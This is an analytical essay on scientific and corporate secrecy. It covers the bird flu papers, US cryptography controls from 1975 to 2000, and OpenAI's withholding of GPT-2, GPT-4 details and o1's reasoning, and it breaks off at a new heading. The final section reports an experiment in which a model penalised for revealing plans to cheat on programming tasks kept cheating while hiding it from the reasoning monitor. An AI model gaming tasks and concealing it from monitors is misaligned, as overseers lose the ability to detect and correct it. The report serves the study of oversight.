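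Mark and Scher say less about who would gain. In 1954 Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act to let private industry use secret nuclear research, because it wanted companies to build power stations. If an AI law did the same, companies with cleared staff could keep using methods that university researchers and new competitors were forbidden to read about. Even if the danger is real, such a law would protect existing companies from competition, much like the Stationers' register.

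### The bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In the bird flu dispute, the information came from research the US government had funded, and the government at first only gave advice. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but more than half of the people with confirmed infections had died. Both teams argued that their results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory would use the papers to start a pandemic.

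In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government, asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to publish the conclusions without the methods. The board could not forbid publication. It wanted officials to give the methods to researchers with a legitimate need, an early form of what AI companies now call vetted access. But Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta, and nobody had a workable system for deciding who should receive the rest. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 circulated had a strong claim to the methods, but each additional recipient made a leak more likely. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

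The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by twelve votes to six to publish Fouchier's. Its members had new information about the experiments, including a clarification that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than many had assumed. They had also seen how hard it was to share the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, a member who disagreed with the outcome, complained that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. As is common in such disputes, the people who best understood the experiments were mostly flu researchers, whose field stood to lose from a restriction.

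The Dutch government had more power than the American board. It held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to a journal abroad, because the knowledge in it could help someone make a biological weapon. Fouchier objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a government may treat a scientific paper as an export. Kawaoka's paper had already appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June 2012.

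In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the experiments to allow time for public discussion. It lasted a year. The pause addressed a danger that secrecy could not, since a virus can escape from a laboratory even if nobody has published how to make it.

### US policy in 2026

US policy has since moved from editing papers towards controlling experiments. The government stopped funding some of this work in 2014, resumed it under a review system in 2017, and suspended it again by executive order in May 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, now bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if it could have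 serious consequences for society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), a column for a group that campaigns against such experiments, Simon Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering the Fouchier and Kawaoka studies. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of particular pathogens, but the new ones can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).

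Scientists whose work might fall under the ban must submit an assessment of its risks and benefits. A single review body then recommends whether the work can go ahead. The policy calls this body independent, but federal funding agencies will set it up. The body must report on its recommendations every year, leaving out security matters and confidential business information. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

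The policy leaves publication largely to the journals and only encourages them to review sensitive papers more strictly. Funding agencies can still require precautions about information as a condition of a grant. The ban does not cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping that research would require a new law. So a company could still run an experiment that a university cannot. The government has asked a working group to consider this gap.

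Microbiologists object to the breadth of the definition. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for spending on safer facilities instead. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. How much legitimate work the ban stops will depend on how agencies interpret it. The policy gives them 180 days to issue guidance, though CIDRAP reported that implementation was planned for mid-November. The 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place.

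### Remembered secrets and forgotten ones

The three disputes differ most in how much outsiders already knew.

| Case | Was the information already available? | Who judged the danger? | How long did secrecy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite figure, 1940 | No, but German physicists could make their own measurements | Physicists and journal editors | About five years, until the US government described the bomb project in 1945 |
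| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Mostly, in scattered sources | One judge, with secret evidence from the government | About six months |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | The main result, but not the full methods | An advisory board, the journals and the Dutch government | About six months from the board's request |

Secrecy lasted longest when few people had the information and nearly all of them agreed to withhold it. The American physicists shared an enemy, knew one another, and had seen France fall. Their own sacrifice also made their warning more credible. In 1979 anyone with enough patience could repeat Morland's research, so an order against one magazine could only delay disclosure. The bird flu board was better qualified than Judge Warren to assess the danger, but it had no way to give the methods to the right people and withhold them from everyone else.

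Three cases are too few to show how often secrecy works, and they are a biased sample. Weart noted that attempts to keep secrets are by nature hard to observe. Historians hear about a secret when it leaks, when someone fights over it in public, or when its holders decide to talk. Suppose scientists and governments withhold 100 dangerous findings, and ten of them leak. If historians learn of nine that leaked and nine that didn't, half of the recorded cases will be failures, although secrecy failed only a tenth of the time.

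Court records have a similar gap, because judges seldom get to examine whether leaked information deserved protection. Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors who charge someone with revealing a secret may have to reveal more of it to prove their case. Officials therefore often prefer to discipline leakers quietly.

The gap also hides needless restrictions, such as a harmless result that a laboratory withholds for decades, so it doesn't necessarily favour those who want more secrecy. Officials can answer any list of failed secrets by mentioning successes they aren't allowed to describe, and outsiders can't check whether those successes prevented any harm. Archives sometimes help eventually. Weart could piece together the physicists' pact because their papers had become available and several of them were willing to answer questions, but his account appeared 36 years after Breit's committee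 began its work.

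## Government limits on cryptography, 1975 to 2000

In 1940 American physicists could agree to hold back their papers because nearly all of them feared a German bomb. In the 1970s the US government wanted similar restraint from researchers in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, but many of these researchers thought the public needed their results. Over the next 25 years, officials used patent law, export licences and the government's buying power to try to slow the spread of strong encryption. Outsiders could test some of the officials' claims by experiment, because those claims were about machines that outsiders could buy or build.

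### What users gained and the NSA lost

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s it was used mostly by governments, partly because sender and receiver had to share a key in advance, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that others might be tapping. This made encryption practical for banks, shops and private citizens. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists information they had to protect, including trade secrets, medical records and credit card numbers.

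The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It feared that foreign governments would learn from American papers that their ciphers were weak and switch to ones it couldn't break. It also feared that academics would rediscover and publish the principles behind American codes. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the government kept some cipher machines in service for decades, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, so a single paper might shorten the life of a whole generation of machines. These fears were reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check them, because if the NSA had named the foreign ciphers it could read, their owners would have changed them.

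The NSA had already influenced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher that most American companies would use. IBM designed it, and the government adopted it in 1977. Each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports from declassified documents that the NSA tried to get IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. Hellman and Diffie campaigned for a stronger standard and lost. In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called it "totally false" that the agency had weakened DES. He later told the magazine that the aim had been a cipher that would protect companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to break it.

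### The letter of 1977

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's work and was about to host a conference on it. He warned that publishing such papers might break the law on arms exports, and described cryptography as one of the "modern weapons technologies". He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

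Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. The lawyer said the university would defend him but could not go to jail for him. At the conference in October, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students while they stood beside him, because the lawyer thought a court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The government took no action.

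The legal threat was weaker than the researchers knew. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to the ideas of private researchers. The department did not publish this opinion, and a congressional subcommittee made it public only 21 months later, in February 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

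Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects he should stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. He has said that he wasn't a neutral judge of the danger. At the height of the dispute over DES and his papers, he decided to stop asking what was right because he thought he would never have more influence on society. He still thinks he would have done most of the same things, but how he made the decision troubled him afterwards.

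### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the government stronger power over anyone who applied for a patent. If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep the invention secret. By 1980 the armed services' patent board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 such orders in forty years. Most covered work by the government or its contractors, but 43 of the 243 orders in the 1979 fiscal year covered applications that had arrived without security markings. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

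George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for a cipher device he had developed with public research money. He could discuss the device only with federal agents, and faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disobeyed. The order came with no explanation of the danger and no stated duration. Davida had already described some of the work in a technical report that the department secretary may have sent to anyone who asked, and he worried that he would have to prove he wasn't the source of a leak. After newspapers reported the case, the government withdrew the order in June. Inman called it a well-meaning attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. He added that Davida would not have received an order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. A foreign government could have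 learned at least as much from a journal article, so the order depended more on Davida's decision to seek a patent than on the danger.

At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Time reported that the scrambler cost about $100, far less than its competitors, and that the NSA had offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they refused. The agency's experts disagreed about the danger. According to an NSA memorandum quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, two directorates opposed the order. One official thought it was too late to suppress a technique that so many unclassified systems already used. The Operations directorate wanted secrecy, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national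 security". The government lifted this order in October 1978. The inventors also had a commercial interest, and Inman complained that their publicists were using the NSA's objection as proof of the scrambler's quality.

Public protest ended both orders within six months, but neither inventor got to test the government's evidence. The NSA then required a board of senior employees to approve any new request, and by 1980 it had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

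### Voluntary review

Inman had also wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, but Congress and the Carter administration were trying to loosen such controls. He turned to persuasion instead. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group whose nine members included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no access to secrets and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the subject needed. It proposed that authors send each paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. An author who disliked the agency's comments could appeal to a committee, but did not have to follow the advice of either. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

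By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Its officials still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through and do serious damage. Such a paper could still have appeared, but compulsory secrecy for the whole field would probably have suppressed more than twenty harmless papers for each one that worried the NSA. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences could copy the system, because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and reviewers who understood the subject. The system collapsed after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

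### Export-grade software and PGP

Export law gave officials their greatest power over companies. The law classed encryption as a munition, so a company could sell a strong cipher freely at home but needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials quickly approved mass-market software for export if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. They again justified the limits by saying that strong ciphers abroad would hide foreign targets from the NSA.

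A software maker could produce a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, as Netscape did with its web browser, or save money by selling the weak one everywhere. The National Research Council found that the export controls also reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, showed how little a 40-bit key protected by recovering one from a Netscape session in about eight days, mostly with spare time on ordinary office workstations.

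Free software was much harder to control. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with far longer keys. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad despite the export rules. In 1993 customs investigators began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone abroad could buy and scan. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so they never had to show in court that PGP had harmed anyone.

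### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* how officials persuaded AT&T to replace DES with a new NSA chip called Clipper. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. Like AT&T, other manufacturers could sell strong encryption abroad if they used Clipper.

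The Clipper chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit cipher but gave the police a way to decrypt them. At the start of each call, the chip transmitted its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Each chip had its own master key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Police with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves, combine them and decrypt the call's key. Officials called this key escrow and presented it as a balance between privacy and law enforcement.

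Outsiders could check little of the Clipper chip system, because the NSA had designed the cipher in secret and the format of the transmitted key, which gave the government access, was classified. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested the hardware to see whether a user could have the strong cipher without government access. The NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish his results. In 1994 he found that the chip's check on the transmitted key was so weak that a computer could find, by trial and error, a fake key that the receiving chip would accept but the police could not use.

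NIST, the government's standards institute, replied that its researchers had known about this. It argued that a user would have to invest "substantial time and trouble", and that the design still met its goal (NIST, 1994). Blaze considered the barrier very low, even by 1993 standards. If NIST was right, officials had accepted a limit to the system without making it clear to the public. But Blaze's result did not show that a stranger could listen to Clipper calls, and a determined criminal could already use PGP. The official argument had always depended on criminals careless enough to use whatever encryption came with the telephone, and his experiment could not measure how many there were.

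Some AT&T executives were baffled that Blaze, an employee, would publish flaws in the company's product, but the managers of Bell Laboratories defended him. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. It required expensive hardware when software could encrypt almost for free, and the store of master keys would have been an attractive target for spies. No other company built a full product around Clipper. The government tried several similar schemes and gave up by the end of the decade.

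### The debate without secrets

Throughout these disputes, officials could say that critics would think differently if they knew what the government knew. Congress asked the National Research Council to study the question, and the council's committee was well placed to judge that claim because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. According to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, they included a former attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, and a former deputy director of the NSA, Ann Caracristi.

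In 1996 the committee members with security clearances concluded that the public could debate cryptography policy reasonably without classified information. They said classified details mattered in particular operations but were not central to the arguments for or against a policy. Their conclusion carries more weight than the same view from critics who had never seen the classified information, and some of these members had spent their careers among people with reason to disagree. The committee also judged that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge, and recommended relaxing them gradually instead of abolishing them. As a first step, it wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily.

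### The DES machine

Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties nonprofit, showed that even 56 bits were too few. According to EFF, US officials had claimed that governments could not read DES-encrypted messages, or that reading one would take multimillion-dollar computer networks several months. EFF and its partners built a machine from an ordinary computer and an array of custom chips for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. It tested more than 88 billion keys a second according to EFF, or more than 92 billion according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*.

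A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possible values. At 90 billion a second, the machine could try them all in about nine days and would on average need half that. It was a little lucky in the contest, because it had covered only about a quarter of the possibilities. The same speed gives these times for other keys:

| Key length | Where it appears in this history | Time to try every key |
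|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export-grade software | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's request for DES | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 9 days |
| 64 bits | The longer key IBM gave up for DES | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper | About 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | Netscape's US browser | About 10²⁰ years |

The EFF machine could attack only DES, and most 40-bit software used other ciphers. But a machine built for those ciphers with similar speed would have let its owner read a foreign customer's credit card number in seconds. The officials who set the limit wanted the NSA to be able to break these keys, but a criminal gang or a rival company with such a machine could have broken them just as easily.

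The experiment refuted the claim about cost, and it was hard to dismiss because EFF published the complete design for others to check. EFF printed the design as a book because posting it on the internet might have broken the export law. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 computers connected over the internet found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999). These results did not address every police concern, since an investigator who must follow a kidnapper's calls as they happen cannot wait a day for each key.

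### Code as speech and the rules of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The government argued that it was regulating what the program did, not the ideas it expressed. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to one another. She then held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked safeguards such as prompt court review. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999.

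The victory did not set a lasting precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government changed the rules before they did. As in the hydrogen bomb case, the government therefore faced no final ruling on its powers. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the Constitution protects source code, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

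The new rules of January 2000 let companies sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified the government. Software companies had lobbied for these changes for years because they were losing foreign customers. By the end of 1997, one count had found DES in 281 foreign products, so American companies that could not export it were mostly leaving the market to foreign competitors.

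### What the police and the NSA lost

The FBI told Congress in 1994 that without effective wiretaps it might fail to stop a terrorist's bomb or catch a spy. The National Research Council published examples from the bureau in which wiretaps had helped prevent a Chicago gang from shooting down an airliner on behalf of Libya, led to 65 convictions for corruption and fraud in defence contracts, and contributed to the case against the spy Aldrich Ames. American courts authorised only about 1,000 wiretaps a year, mostly in drug and gambling cases, but the police often had no safer way to get the same evidence.

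These examples show that wiretaps were valuable, but not how many criminals would have encrypted their calls or how many of those would have chosen a chip that the police could unlock. The committee thought that encrypted files were arguably a much larger threat to investigations than encrypted calls, since the police seized records far more often than they tapped telephones.

Official figures show that in 2010, ten years after the rules changed, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six. Blaze explains that they could usually get the message or the key from one of the computers at either end. But he had opposed Clipper, and the figures leave out any wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption to defeat them. After he wrote, the report for 2012 became the first to record wiretaps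 that encryption had defeated. It recorded four, and the numbers have grown since.

The NSA's losses remain mostly secret. Inman told *Stanford Magazine* that the harm was smaller than he had feared because few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first. His admission is credible because he had good reason to defend his old warnings, but it covers only the early years. He has also changed his priorities. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies as well as the government.

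The weak ciphers remained a risk to users after the rules that had produced them ended. Many websites and browsers still supported the export-grade options in 2015, when researchers found two ways to exploit them. In the first, called FREAK, an attacker who controlled part of the connection could trick a browser and a website into using a 512-bit public key, the old export limit for that kind of cipher. Public keys need to be longer than secret ones because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts to break them, and by 2015 anyone could break a 512-bit key within hours on about $100 of rented computing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

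The second flaw, Logjam, affected the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of preparation on that number, researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that 7 percent of the million most popular websites with encryption were exposed. Browser makers then released updates that refused the short keys, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring them.

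## OpenAI's reasons for secrecy, from GPT-2 to hidden reasoning

For 25 years US officials gave much the same reason for restricting encryption, that it would hide foreign messages from the NSA. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its stated reasons for secrecy in less than half that time. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. In 2019 it held back a language model because people might misuse it, and in 2023 it refused to say how it had built another, citing competition as well as safety. Its own documents record most of these changes, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, revealed more.

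### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, who led the research, replied within the hour. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains the whole exchange.

Sutskever argued that if an AI improved too quickly for anyone to correct it (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that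 sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The email therefore gives safety as the reason for future secrecy and recruitment as a reason for openness in the meantime. Recruitment was urgent. On the day of the launch, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was about to make OpenAI's staff huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. The email doesn't go that far, because it doesn't say recruitment was the only reason. But when *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman's draft answer said, without mentioning hiring, that this was best for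 the world in the short term and that a dangerous technology might be different.

The safety argument is more believable in this email than it would be in a press release, because Sutskever was writing privately to three colleagues and OpenAI had no product to protect. Before the launch, Altman had also proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. The founders seem to have meant what they wrote about safety, though the argument still depends on a takeoff that may never happen.

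OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that Musk had agreed to less openness. The main text of its post quoted Sutskever but replaced the clause about recruitment with an ellipsis. OpenAI attached the full email below.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

GPT-2 was a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and published a paper on how it worked, but withheld the training code, the dataset and all but the smallest of four versions. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the harms the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and that it was not sure its decision was right. It hoped the restrictions would reduce the number who did so at first and give people time to discuss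 what to do.

It then released the larger versions one at a time.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its news stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the exercise, describes two Cornell experiments. In the first, the researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a *New York Times* article, had each version continue it 20 times, and showed readers the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger versions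 scored around 75 percent, statistically similar to the real articles. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that 72 percent of one group of readers believed the synthetic stories and 83 percent believed the real ones.

The researchers had picked the best samples, so these figures show what a patient propagandist could achieve. For the second experiment, they filtered out obvious failures with a script, which is closer to how a spammer would work. The scores in the table come from that experiment. Readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

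OpenAI said the small difference between the last two scores made it more willing to release the largest model. This argument about marginal risk is reasonable as far as it goes, but OpenAI had itself released the 774-million-parameter version three months earlier. In a staged release, each step makes the next one look small, so a developer who only compares neighbouring versions could convince itself to release almost anything.

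Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings. The resulting models produced propaganda consistent with each ideology. The University of Oregon looked for biases in GPT-2, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output.

OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95 percent accuracy, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them synthetic, and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It catches 95 of the synthetic posts but also flags 495 written by humans, so about five out of six flagged posts are false positives. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

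### Replicas and the search for misuse

OpenAI also watched public forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no working code or clear case of misuse. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

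This finding is weak evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, because for most of the period people on those forums could get only the smaller versions. But it suggests that unskilled users were less eager or less able to misuse a language model than OpenAI had feared. The report also attributed the talk of misuse to the media attention that followed the announcement, which is a mild case of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

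By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs that month, partly to show that it could be done. By November other developers had released even larger models, so the last weeks of the delay protected almost no one. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

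### A norm or a publicity stunt?

OpenAI's defenders could point to developers who became more careful. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the software company Hugging Face withheld some of its models. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision because fake media had never been so easy to make, while people depended heavily on social media for the truth. The delay also held researchers back only a little, since they had the paper and a small model at once and waited nine months for the rest.

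Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic specialists in language were mostly unimpressed. Many said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to attract publicity. The announcement did attract publicity, and it ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But publicity was also necessary to teach the public to distrust what it read online, so the attention doesn't show which purpose mattered more.

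OpenAI's later conduct counts in its favour. It named specific harms, let outsiders test the models, published unfavourable results about its detector, and ended the restriction within the year. A company mainly interested in shutting out competitors would hardly have given them the finished model. The danger looks modest in hindsight, since people can now freely download far more capable models. OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, though it wrote at the time that GPT-2 often needed several attempts to produce a good sample and sometimes described fires burning under water.

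OpenAI chose its own examiners, which was the weaker part of the arrangement. Each partner negotiated access with the company, and most signed an agreement or used an interface that OpenAI controlled. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access in a staged release, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. Staged release also requires the developer to keep the later stages secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some experts still recommended it, but also that the model weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release in 2022.

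### GPT-3 and GPT-4

With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing the model itself. Customers instead sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back, and the company soon charged for this. OpenAI said that sales would fund its research, that small companies could not run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. The last is a real advantage, because nobody can cut off a person who has already downloaded a model.

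In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Others could still use the model through OpenAI's interface, but only Microsoft got the underlying technology. Safety can explain why OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, but not easily why it made its one exception for its largest investor. GPT-2's early users, by contrast, had been researchers without commercial rights.

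OpenAI's stated purpose also changed. Willison, a programmer, compared successive versions of its mission statement and found that until 2021 OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". From then on, it said it intended to develop and deploy that technology itself.

OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 that included the model's size and the sources of its training data. But its technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used, how the dataset was built and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons in one sentence of the report, the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. It also said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

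The GPT-2 announcement had not given competition as a reason. Competition now came first, and Sutskever told the news site *The Verge* that it mattered more than safety at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. His safety argument was close to the one in his 2016 email, that published methods would help careless or malicious people build something powerful. The fear behind the GPT-2 decision was different, since OpenAI had published the method and withheld the full model.

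Both reasons can be sincere, but giving them together makes the restriction hard to test. Even if an outsider showed that some detail, such as the model's approximate size, was safe to publish, OpenAI could still have a reason to hide it, because the detail might be what Bostrom calls a competitiveness hazard. The secrecy also made GPT-4's strong results on many examinations harder to verify. Outsiders could not inspect the training data, so they had to rely largely on OpenAI's own checks of whether it contained the questions.

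### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that this method made o1 much better at mathematics, science and programming. Users saw the answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

OpenAI's safety argument is that if a model's reasoning is legible and reflects how it reaches its answers, the company can read it for signs that the model is, say, trying to manipulate a user. This works only if the reasoning is unfiltered, so OpenAI must not train the model to make it polite or compliant with company policy. Reasoning without this training may contain offensive or dangerous passages, which OpenAI did not want to show the public. The company said it had weighed "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option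 to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, which is a form of distillation. A smaller model learns little from the answer to a hard problem, but a worked solution shows it which steps to take, how to check them and when to abandon a bad approach. OpenAI had paid for the training that produced those steps, and a rival could have collected them for the price of the queries.

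Willison was unhappy with the decision because he builds software on such models and wants to see how they handle his instructions. A developer who gets a wrong answer from o1 can't tell whether it misread the question, used a false fact or made an arithmetic error, and the summary may leave out the step where it went wrong. OpenAI also charged developers for the hidden text, though they could see only its length.

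Hiding the reasoning hurts auditors more, because outsiders without access cannot check how well OpenAI's monitoring works or what it finds, and that monitoring was the company's case for hiding the reasoning. In the first days after o1's release, OpenAI warned some users that they might lose access after they tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning. A company could avoid much of this problem by showing the raw text to independent auditors under a confidentiality agreement, much as OpenAI now gives approved users some cybersecurity capabilities that it refuses to others.

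Good evidence supports one part of the safety argument, that training a model to produce presentable reasoning can make the reasoning useless as a warning system. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described an experiment in which they penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. This is a reason to leave the reasoning alone during training. It supports hiding the reasoning from users only if showing it would create irresistible pressure to clean it up, which OpenAI has not demonstrated.

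### Open weights again

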